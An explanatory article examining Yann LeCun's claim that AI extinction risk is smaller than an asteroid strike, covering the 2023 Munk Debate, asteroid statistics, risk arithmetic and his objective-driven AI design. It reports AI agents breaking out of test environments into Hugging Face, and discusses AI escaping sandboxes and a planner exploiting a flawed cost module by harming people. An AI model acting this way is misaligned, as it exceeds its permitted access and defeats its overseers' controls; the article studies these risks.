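# Yann LeCun's claim that AI extinction risk is smaller than an asteroid strike

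## What LeCun said, and when

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind the current AI boom, and journalists often call them the "godfathers" of AI. LeCun was for years chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. Hinton and Bengio have both come to fear that AI could end in catastrophe for humanity, but LeCun has not. In 2023 he likened the chance that AI wipes out humanity to the chance that an asteroid does. The comparison has since circulated in at least two wordings, along with a percentage that he seems never to have given.

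LeCun's remark was part of an argument that became public in the spring of 2023. Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. When CBS asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered "That's not inconceivable", according to Digital Trends. Bengio thought that the systems of the day were nowhere near posing such a threat, but he published an essay, also in May, on how later, autonomous ones might. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed it, according to Fortune (2026). Others in the field were baffled. A newsletter column titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* quoted the statement a week later.

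At a Meta event in Paris that June, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that he called an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He made the asteroid comparison a week later.

### What the estimates are estimates of

Extinction risk is the probability that an event or a technology kills every human being within a stated period. Existential risk is wider and also includes any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a lasting loss of control over its own affairs. Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated the debate at which LeCun brought up asteroids, meant the wider sense. In an interview for The Hub, a Canadian news site, he explained "existential" as meaning the end of human civilisation, or a setback from which civilisation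 could not get back on course.

The shorthand p(doom) is even looser. It means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this kind, and people often give one without a period or definition. Estimates depend heavily on the definition. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, includes a study in which the same experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a description that doesn't specify whether anyone would survive.

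LeCun's comparison is narrower than most of the figures that people set beside it, because it concerns only extinction, whether by AI or by asteroid. A future in which people live on under the control of machines would count towards existential risk and many p(doom) estimates, but not towards extinction risk. Someone could think such a future fairly likely and still agree with LeCun about extinction.

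### The Munk Debate

LeCun's only asteroid comparison with a firm date is from 22 June 2023, when he took part in a Munk Debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. A Canadian charity stages these debates before live audiences, and this one's motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." The hall was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a public call for a moratorium on AI development, argued for the motion. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, an AI and cognitive science researcher at the Santa Fe Institute.

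According to a viewer's account, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), each speaker had six minutes to open, followed by brief rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion, and closing statements. Von Wendt summarized the four positions in a table. It lists the probability of an existential risk ("x-risk") from AI as above 10% for Tegmark, "negligible" for Mitchell, and "As small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid" for LeCun.

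The wording "as small as" comes from a table in which von Wendt, who admits to being "heavily biased" towards the side opposing LeCun, summarises each speaker in a phrase or two. The same row had given Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%, and Bengio wrote in to say this was his estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI. The table is therefore good evidence of what LeCun meant but poor evidence of his exact words. It is hard to doubt that he made some such comparison on stage, because von Wendt also remembers Tegmark putting the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. The exact sentence would have to come from the recording, Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023), which runs to an hour and 33 minutes.

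Griffiths interviewed all four speakers before the debate. LeCun's interview with The Hub, earlier that day, contains neither the asteroid comparison nor any number. He argued that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and that machines will have no wish to dominate anybody. He allowed that people might fail to find a way of making advanced AI safe, but said that in that case "we're just not going to build it". He reminded Griffiths of the nuclear-powered cars of the 1950s, which engineers considered seriously and then dropped as too dangerous. His low odds therefore assume that people won't build advanced AI if they can't make it safe. They don't imply that any superintelligence (an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would be harmless regardless of who built it or how carelessly.

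The audience voted before and after the debate. Beforehand, 67% favoured the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The first result to appear was 61% to 39%, which the organisers later corrected to 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won under the debate's rules because they gained ground, although almost two-thirds of the voters still thought AI was an existential threat.

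The win was very narrow. Von Wendt points out that nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email, and those who did may have differed from those who had voted in the hall. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points was the net change. Many more people may have switched sides in opposite directions, cancelling each other out.

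### Where "under 0.01%" comes from

Lists of p(doom) estimates now commonly give LeCun's as less than 0.01%, dated April 2024. That is the date of a TechRadar news story, *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which was mainly about Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999999%. The story presents LeCun as the optimistic extreme, at "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", but doesn't quote him. It refers readers to a list for other people's estimates.

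That list was very probably PauseAI's. PauseAI describes LeCun as one of the "three godfathers of AI" who "works at Meta", and adds in brackets "less likely than an asteroid"; TechRadar has all of these details in nearly the same words. Another version of PauseAI's list includes the note "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" with Hinton's estimate, and TechRadar gives Hinton 10% for AI wiping us out in the next 20 years. If TechRadar's story drew on the list, the two sources for "less likely than" are the same source, a campaign group's one-line summary. PauseAI links its percentages to sources, but the post or interview in which LeCun used those words has not been found.

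The two versions of the claim have different sources. "As small as" comes from someone who had watched the debate. "Less likely than" comes from PauseAI, whose entry may be based on a separate remark by LeCun, perhaps on X, where he posts often, or on the Toronto remark, altered in retelling. It is safest to say that he rated the risk from AI as similar to or lower than the risk from an asteroid.

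LeCun probably never gave a number. No source quotes him stating a percentage, and the "less than 0.01%" attributed to him looks like a list compiler's conversion of his asteroid comparison. It is also a poor conversion. One in 10,000 is ten thousand times Tegmark's figure for the asteroid, so if LeCun meant the comparison at all literally, his estimate would be far below 0.01%.

### From asteroids to nuclear war

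His tone did not soften over the next few years. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he replied, "that's complete B.S.," a remark that TechSpot also reported. But his comparison changed in September 2026, during an episode that brought p(doom) to a far larger public.

The dispute began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. On leaving, he accused the leading laboratories on X of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It attracted so much attention because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported it (alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend). Hubinger put the odds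 of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Unlike most people who give such estimates, he specified both the outcome and the period, so his figure directly contradicts LeCun's claim. Many people thought the estimate absurd. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but granted that Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the two companies believe.

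In the same week, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered estimates from well-known people. LeCun said AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and Axios paraphrased him as saying that any guess is a wild one. Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, had similarly told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The two old colleagues agree that the numbers are uncertain but disagree about the order of magnitude, which LeCun's "a lot less likely" addresses without giving a figure.

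Taken alone, LeCun's September 2026 comparison with nuclear holocaust is a much weaker claim than his 2023 comparison with an asteroid strike. On any ordinary view, a nuclear holocaust is far likelier than a fatal asteroid, so a risk can be well below the first and still far above the second. Someone who put AI doom at one in a thousand and nuclear holocaust at one in twenty could honestly say what LeCun said in September 2026 but not what he said in 2023. A nuclear holocaust might also leave survivors, while an asteroid that wipes us out by definition would not. But this doesn't show that he had changed his view, because anyone who believes the asteroid ranking will also accept the nuclear one, and LeCun has not retracted the asteroid claim.

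His comments three weeks later suggest that he hadn't changed his view. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, met him in New York and reported that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" came from his answer about recent incidents of AI agents going rogue. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and LeCun blamed the people who had built the test environments, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". The headline combines the two answers. This doesn't misrepresent him much, since not being worried "at all" is about as strong, but having "zero concerns" doesn't mean putting the probability at zero, and he didn't say that it did.

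### Accusations of interest

Each side has accused the other of arguing out of financial interest. After the Toronto debate, von Wendt liked LeCun better than before but still wondered whether his optimism was sincere or came from his job at Meta. The question was fair, since Meta was building the technology under discussion and LeCun argued on stage that AI development should be open-source, which was also Meta's competitive strategy.

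LeCun makes the opposite charge against the heads of AI companies. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he advises people not to listen to them, because anyone selling AI has a "vested interest" in making it sound powerful. Hubinger's post invited the same suspicion, as it came weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Yet LeCun's own remarks to Forlini are hard to reconcile with the charge. He called the message that AI can kill us all "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and he called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. In that interview LeCun traced the fear to effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that has long treated AI as a grave danger, and called its followers in the laboratories paranoid. Money also explains little about Hinton,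 who gave up a post at Google to speak, or about Coxon, who quit Anthropic shortly before the flotation.

LeCun's departure from Meta has provided a rough test of the charge against him. In November 2025 Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that he was in early talks to fund a start-up for "world models", AI systems that learn how their surroundings work from video and spatial data instead of from text alone. By May 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs. His statements that autumn, when he no longer had a job at Meta to protect, were no milder than those he had made while working there. That counts against the idea that Meta was the reason for them. He is still building an AI company, though, and he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is bad for the industry.

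## How large the asteroid risk is, and what the comparison requires

An asteroid strike is one of the few threats to humanity with a measured probability, because astronomers can count the asteroids that might hit the Earth and have found most of the big ones. The probability depends heavily on the asteroid's size, because asteroids that could wreck a region hit far more often than ones that could kill everybody.

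### How often asteroids hit

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated how often an asteroid at least 140 metres across strikes the Earth in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*. They generated five million imaginary asteroids with realistic orbits, followed each one for 150 years using NASA's orbit-calculation service, and found three impacts. For the roughly 22,800 real objects of that size, this gives a chance of about 9 in 100,000 a year, or one impact every 11,000 years. Three impacts are too few to give a precise rate, but the result falls within the range of the earlier estimates they list, which date back to 1941 and run from about 1 to 50 in 100,000 a year.

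Over a century, that is nearly a 1% chance. If LeCun had meant any strike of this size, he would have been putting the risk of extinction from AI at nearly 1% a century, which hardly dismisses it. But a strike of this size wouldn't end humanity, and an asteroid at the small end of the range might kill nobody if it fell in the ocean.

Asteroid impacts start to have global effects when the asteroid is about a kilometre across. According to the US National Academies, an impact of that size could make crops fail worldwide for several years, though some people would probably survive the famine. An asteroid about 10 km across is the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, and the dust from a large enough impact could block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis. Nobody knows exactly how big an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone, because researchers have very little data on global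 effects.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives rates for both sizes in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km across hits Earth in about one in 6,000 centuries, and one above 10 km in about one in 1.5 million. For the coming century, Ord lowers the odds to about 1 in 120,000 for the smaller size and less than 1 in 150 million for the larger, because astronomers have found nearly all of these asteroids and ruled out impacts from them.

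NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids larger than a kilometre and estimates that 50 remain to be found, so the search for asteroids of that size is about 95% complete. The search for asteroids larger than 140 metres is less than half complete, with 11,373 found and about 14,000 still to be found. In The Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, the planetary scientist Nancy Chabot says that no known asteroid of significant size is on course to hit the Earth for the foreseeable future. The undiscovered asteroids probably move much like the known ones. Nugent and colleagues call them "known unknowns", although they say objects from outside the solar system could be an exception.

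In 2022 NASA also showed that it could push an asteroid off course. Its DART spacecraft crashed into an asteroid's moon about 150 metres across, changing the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres a second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. Given years or decades of warning, a similar mission could plausibly divert an asteroid of about that size. A 10 km asteroid has roughly 300,000 times the volume, so DART is no evidence that anyone could divert one that large. Extinction by asteroid is unlikely because huge asteroids are rare and astronomers know where nearly all of them are.

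### Per year or per century

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century. An earlier paper, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), cites an expert estimate of one in a billion a year for a large impact, or about one in 10 million a century.

Tegmark's figure in the Toronto debate was one in 100 million, but von Wendt, who reported it, gives no period. If Tegmark meant per year, the risk is one in a million a century, the same as Ord's total. If he meant per century, it is one in 100 million a century, close to Ord's figure for asteroids above 10 km. One in a million a century is the fairest figure to test LeCun's claim against, because it is the highest of these extinction-level figures and so the easiest for his estimate of AI risk to fall below.

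The 0.01% that lists attribute to LeCun is inconsistent with his claim even if it is read as a risk per century, because it is a hundred times the asteroid risk over that period. Hubinger estimates a risk of over 10% within a decade. The asteroid risk over a decade is about one in 10 million, so Hubinger's estimate is more than a million times the upper limit implied by LeCun's claim.

That gap was easy to miss on stage. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, a viewer's notes on the event, Tegmark said his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible". A one-in-10,000 chance of extinction this century would fit both statements, since it is above zero and many people would call it negligible, but it would contradict LeCun's claim that the risk is smaller than that of an asteroid strike.

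### How sure LeCun would have to be

LeCun's low estimate rests on arguments, and arguments can be wrong. Ord and colleagues worked out what that does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound. Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

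Suppose that LeCun is 99% sure of his case, that AI cannot cause extinction if he is right, and that there is a 1% chance of extinction if he is wrong. The total risk is then 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the asteroid risk. To match the asteroid risk of one in a million, he would have to be 99.99% sure. The table gives the confidence he would need under other assumptions.

| Risk of extinction if the argument is wrong | Confidence needed to match one in a million | Confidence needed to match one in 100 million |
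|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| 1% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.99% |

That much confidence is rarely justified, even in the hard sciences. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that before the first atomic test, the physicist Hans Bethe correctly calculated that the bomb almost certainly could not set the atmosphere on fire. But in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Both calculations came from excellent physicists using equations they had tested, whereas LeCun's argument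 is informal and concerns machines that nobody has built.

LeCun could reach 99.99% by having more than one argument. If two arguments are independent and either is enough by itself, there is danger only if both fail. Two such arguments at 99% each would fail together one time in 10,000, which is what the 1% row of the table requires. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider this way, with three layers of argument about black holes, each of which would apply if the one before it failed. LeCun also has two main arguments, that engineers can make AI safe and that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. But they don't look independent, because both assume that the people who build a system can determine what it will want. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments are weakened.

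### Objections to the calculation

A sceptic can fairly complain that the 1% is made up. Asteroid rates come from telescopes and a physical record, and any error in them is probably a factor of ten or so. We have no record of superintelligences to estimate a rate from. Using a guess in a formula doesn't make the result a measurement, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what the equivalent number should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

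*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to rely on rough and contested expert judgements. In *Munk AI debate*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines astronomers seeing a fleet of alien spaceships approaching. Nobody would have a validated model of the danger, yet it would be wrong to call it obviously negligible. These replies show that a risk can be serious without data, but they don't show that AI risk is serious. The lack of data is an equal problem for LeCun, who needs a number for AI risk to rank it below asteroid risk.

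The debaters in Toronto also discussed Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could prove that it wasn't there, but that would be no reason to believe in it. Similarly, anyone can invent a story in which a new technology kills everyone, and nobody can prove that the story has zero probability. If a tiny chance of vast harm were enough reason to stop a technology, we would have to stop all of them. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over the wallet.

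According to an automated summary of the recording, Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, someone in the debate, evidently Bengio, replied that there is no evidence of the teapot but clear evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. Ord and colleagues respond similarly to the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. The teapot analogy defeats anyone whose whole case is that doom can't be disproved, but not someone who describes how AI might escape control and gives that a modest probability. LeCun could still say that 1% is far too high.

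AI also differs from asteroids in that people decide whether and how to build it, and LeCun expects them not to build it if they can't make it safe. An estimate of AI risk is therefore partly a forecast of how people will behave, and people can prevent a predicted disaster by heeding the warning. Byrnes compares this to fires in cities. An outsider can truthfully say that fires rarely spread across a whole city, but the fire chief has to treat the danger as real, because the fire brigade's work is why they rarely do.

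This is a good reason not to treat the probability as fixed, but it doesn't make LeCun's ranking any easier to defend. *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a blog discussion, distinguishes the claim that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop" from the claim that there is no threat. LeCun makes the first claim. To rank AI risk below asteroid risk on that basis, he has to be extremely sure that everyone able to build dangerous AI will notice the danger in time and hold back. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, by the philosopher Erez Firt, mentions Chernobyl and lost submarines, which people had also meant to make safe.

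LeCun's best reply is that a bad argument for safety doesn't make the thing dangerous. Physicists ran the RHIC, a particle collider on Long Island, for five years on a safety case with a real gap. Tegmark himself, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found the gap, and after correcting it they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. AI could likewise be harder to control than LeCun thinks without killing everyone, because people might catch the problem early or suffer a disaster that most of them survive. The example's 1% chance of extinction if LeCun is wrong already means that humanity survives 99 times out of 100. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to 0.01% needs to be only 99% sure of LeCun's argument to accept his comparison, and that much confidence is not outlandish. The dispute then depends on how likely extinction is if he is wrong, and he has never published an estimate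 of that.

### What other people estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey, from 2023, in which AI researchers each answered one of three versions of a question about extinction risk. Asked for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another 655 answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The remaining 661 estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10%.

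That last result is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered each version, but the answers are still evidently rough. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, takes the similar answers across versions as a sign that the finding is robust. It is robust enough for this comparison, since a factor of two hardly matters when 5% is 50,000 times one in a million. Counting disempowerment along with extinction matters more, but even if only a hundredth of that 5% were literal extinction, the result would be 500 times the asteroid risk.

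Skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with both specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters, the closest thing LeCun has to an organised body of support, rated extinction from AI several times less likely than the specialists did, but still far more likely than extinction by asteroid.

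*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Ord's estimates are the easiest to compare with LeCun's claim because they use the same definition and period for both dangers. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a million from asteroids and comets, which makes the risk from AI 100,000 times as large.

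Two newer results are weaker evidence than they may appear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the 2023 question before the event began, but these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models that were given the 2023 question. Their median was 10%, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from what people have written, so their agreement mostly reflects human opinion.

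All of these figures are far above the asteroid risk, but they may not be reliable. Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses and, Axios reports, says the people who make them are "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios also explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Respondents also like round numbers, and few would think to write 0.0001% even if they thought the danger remote. So a sceptic has good reason to doubt the 5% and 10% figures. But LeCun's comparison depends on the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and gut feeling can't distinguish those either.

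## Whether AI safety is an ordinary engineering problem

In an interview with The Hub, while describing how people will build human-level AI, LeCun said that nobody can yet explain how to make such AI safe because nobody has invented it. He compared demanding an answer now to demanding safe turbojets in 1930.

LeCun argues that people will have to build human-level AI deliberately and that it won't just emerge from some program. He expects them to start with systems that have similar abilities but are much less intelligent than people. They will run these systems in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where they can switch a program off, and gradually make them smarter. People can fly without worrying because the industry put enormous resources into making jet engines reliable, and LeCun expects AI to need a similarly "difficult, arduous" effort.

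He has hardly changed the argument since. In Seoul in October 2026, he said AI development with proper safety standards is safer than making jets, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI improves too gradually, field by field, for a superhuman system to appear suddenly and rule over people.

### Learning from mistakes

AI has so far improved in steps, as LeCun expected. His claim that nothing will emerge unplanned is weaker. A company can set out to build a more capable model and choose its training data and training method, but it doesn't specify the model's abilities one by one, and it finds out what the model can do by testing it. LeCun himself told The Hub that very large models have properties that are "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising".

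This makes one of Tegmark's objections harder to answer. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark grants that people have usually made technology safe by learning from mistakes, as when they invented the fire extinguisher after enough fires. But he argues that this stops working once a technology is so powerful that a single accident could outweigh all its benefits. Jets became safe by learning from mistakes. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage and traced the failure to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they built aircraft, but nobody would be left to do the same after an AI accident that killed everyone.

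LeCun argues that the mistakes will come early, while the systems are too weak to do much damage. This is a good answer for most faults, because a weak system that misreads its instructions will do so in the sandbox, where its makers can see it. The argument is less convincing for faults that appear only in strong systems. Watching a system that can't escape doesn't show whether it would if it could, so the first real test comes with the first system that might succeed. Aircraft engineers face a milder version of this problem with every new design, but they have well-tested equations for how metal bends and air flows. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

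LeCun's plan also relies on laboratories to test each new system in a secure sandbox. He told Forlini that the recent incidents with AI agents, including July's break-in at Hugging Face, were "totally preventable", and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the incidents are only weak evidence that machines are becoming uncontrollable. But by his own account, some of the leading laboratories can't build the sandboxes his plan requires.

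### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun also has a specific design in mind, which he calls objective-driven AI. He told The Hub that he had found a potential solution to the safety problem, though nobody had built it and he didn't know whether it would work. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes the underlying architecture. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides for a talk he gave at MIT a month after the debate, explains how the design is meant to address safety.

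A perception module summarizes the current state of the world from what the system senses. A planner, which LeCun calls the "actor", proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to. A cost module then scores the predicted states, giving worse states higher scores. The planner adjusts the actions until it has the lowest-scoring sequence it can find, and then the system acts. Engineers already control machinery this way, using a method called model predictive control. LeCun wants to add a world model that the system learns for itself.

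In its simplest form, the planner looks for the actions that minimise:

Total cost = C(s_T) + G(s_1) + G(s_2) + … + G(s_T)

Here s_1 to s_T are the predicted states after each step, C measures how far the last state is from the goal, and G is the penalty for violating guardrails, LeCun's term for safety constraints built into the system's objectives. Because G applies to every step, a plan can't score well by reaching the right result in a dangerous way.

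One of LeCun's own examples of a guardrail is a rule that a robot shouldn't swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. Suppose that someone asks a robot to take a knife to the sink while another person is standing in the way. With invented numbers, the planner might compare three plans:

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the knife across, past the person | 2 | 100 | 102 |
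| Wait for the person to move, then carry it across | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave the knife where it is | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The robot waits without needing to be trained for this particular kitchen, because the guardrail applies to any plan whose consequences the world model can predict.

The same example shows how a guardrail can fail. If the person never moves, and the penalty for leaving the knife is 500 instead of 50, swinging it becomes the plan with the lowest total penalty. The designers could set the guardrail's penalty so high that nothing outweighs it, but a robot that treated any chance of hurting someone as infinitely bad would never pick up a knife. The guardrail also fails if the world model doesn't predict that a child is about to run in, because there is then no dangerous state to score. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem.

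In 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people won't be able to keep smarter machines permanently subservient, and should instead give them something like a mother's instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a "simplified version" of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun's version has two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules like the one about the knife, which comes from the same post. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he compared these hard-coded goals to the instincts that evolution gave animals. The two men agree less than LeCun's reply suggests, since Hinton thinks submission will fail.

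### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

An engineer can at least begin to write down a rule about knives, but empathy is much harder. Byrnes (2023) makes this his main point in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like, but objects to LeCun's treatment of the "intrinsic cost", the hard-wired part of the cost module, which LeCun says determines how the system will behave. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

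The 2022 paper only briefly suggests what the intrinsic cost might contain, such as pain, hunger, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and pleasure at other people's joy. Some of these could make a system harder to control. If a robot's costs rise as its battery runs down, for example, it has a reason to stop people from keeping it away from the charger.

Byrnes worries more about the drives meant to make the robot kind, because nobody knows how to write them as code. He guesses at one method, in which developers would pay people to label video frames by whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot, train a neural network to reproduce the labels, and freeze that network inside the cost module. A robot built this way could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin drips, because they would be close by, happy and grateful.

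A rule against heroin drips wouldn't solve the underlying problem. The network has learned from ordinary scenes but will have to score scenes unlike any of them, and the critic has the same difficulty with its predictions. Such errors might not matter much if they came up at random, but the planner searches for whatever scores best. Suppose it considers a million plans and the cost module judges 99.9% of them correctly. The module still misjudges a thousand, and any bad plan it mistakes for a wonderful one will rank at the top. The problem gets worse as the planner becomes more capable, because it searches more widely and finds more of these mistakes.

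LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the system's behaviour can't drift. People discussing Byrnes's post raised a difficulty with this too. If the cost module reads the world model's internal representation of a scene instead of the raw video, its input will change as the world model learns, and a fixed formula may end up measuring something different. One commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning until it barely changed over five years, which would be a serious handicap for any product. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might fix the problems he describes.

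Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains somehow produce kindness, and he is working on finding one. But he objects to leaving safety until last, because researchers could then discover, and even publish, how to build a powerful, callous system before anyone knows how to build a kind one.

LeCun doesn't seem to have answered him in detail. He has said more generally that debate about alignment is speculation until there is a design for human-level AI, and that nobody "solves" the safety of cars or turbojets, because engineers make them reliable by continually refining them. In his slides, he also compares writing objectives for AI to making laws, which people already do for "superhuman entities", presumably companies and governments. Laws keep most companies in check, and courts and police that no company can overpower enforce them. Even so, companies pay clever people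 to find loopholes, and legislators often close these only after the damage is done.

Byrnes has shown that the part of objective-driven AI that would make it safe doesn't exist yet. This doesn't prove that such AI can't be safe, but it makes it hard to have the near-certainty that LeCun's asteroid comparison requires.

### The bet against language models

LeCun told The Hub that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems that companies are building for products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are "intrinsically unsafe". He bet that they would disappear within five years, by mid-2028, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan.

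His slides give a mathematical reason. An LLM writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right about 90% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer is right less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that these models were "doomed" without a major redesign.

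The formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that a model can never recover from a mistake. But a model that notices a wrong step and goes back can write long, correct answers. A single wrong step can ruin a proof, yet LeCun now accepts that AI can prove mathematical theorems, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on the Seoul event by the Chinese finance portal 金融界.

As of December 2026, the bet has 18 months left and LeCun looks likely to lose it. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still descend from LLMs. He could argue that they have changed a good deal. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to choose the best, and says they are "no longer pure LLMs". But these systems are modified LLMs, and he regards their method as a very primitive form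 of the search he has in mind. He still considers LLMs a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

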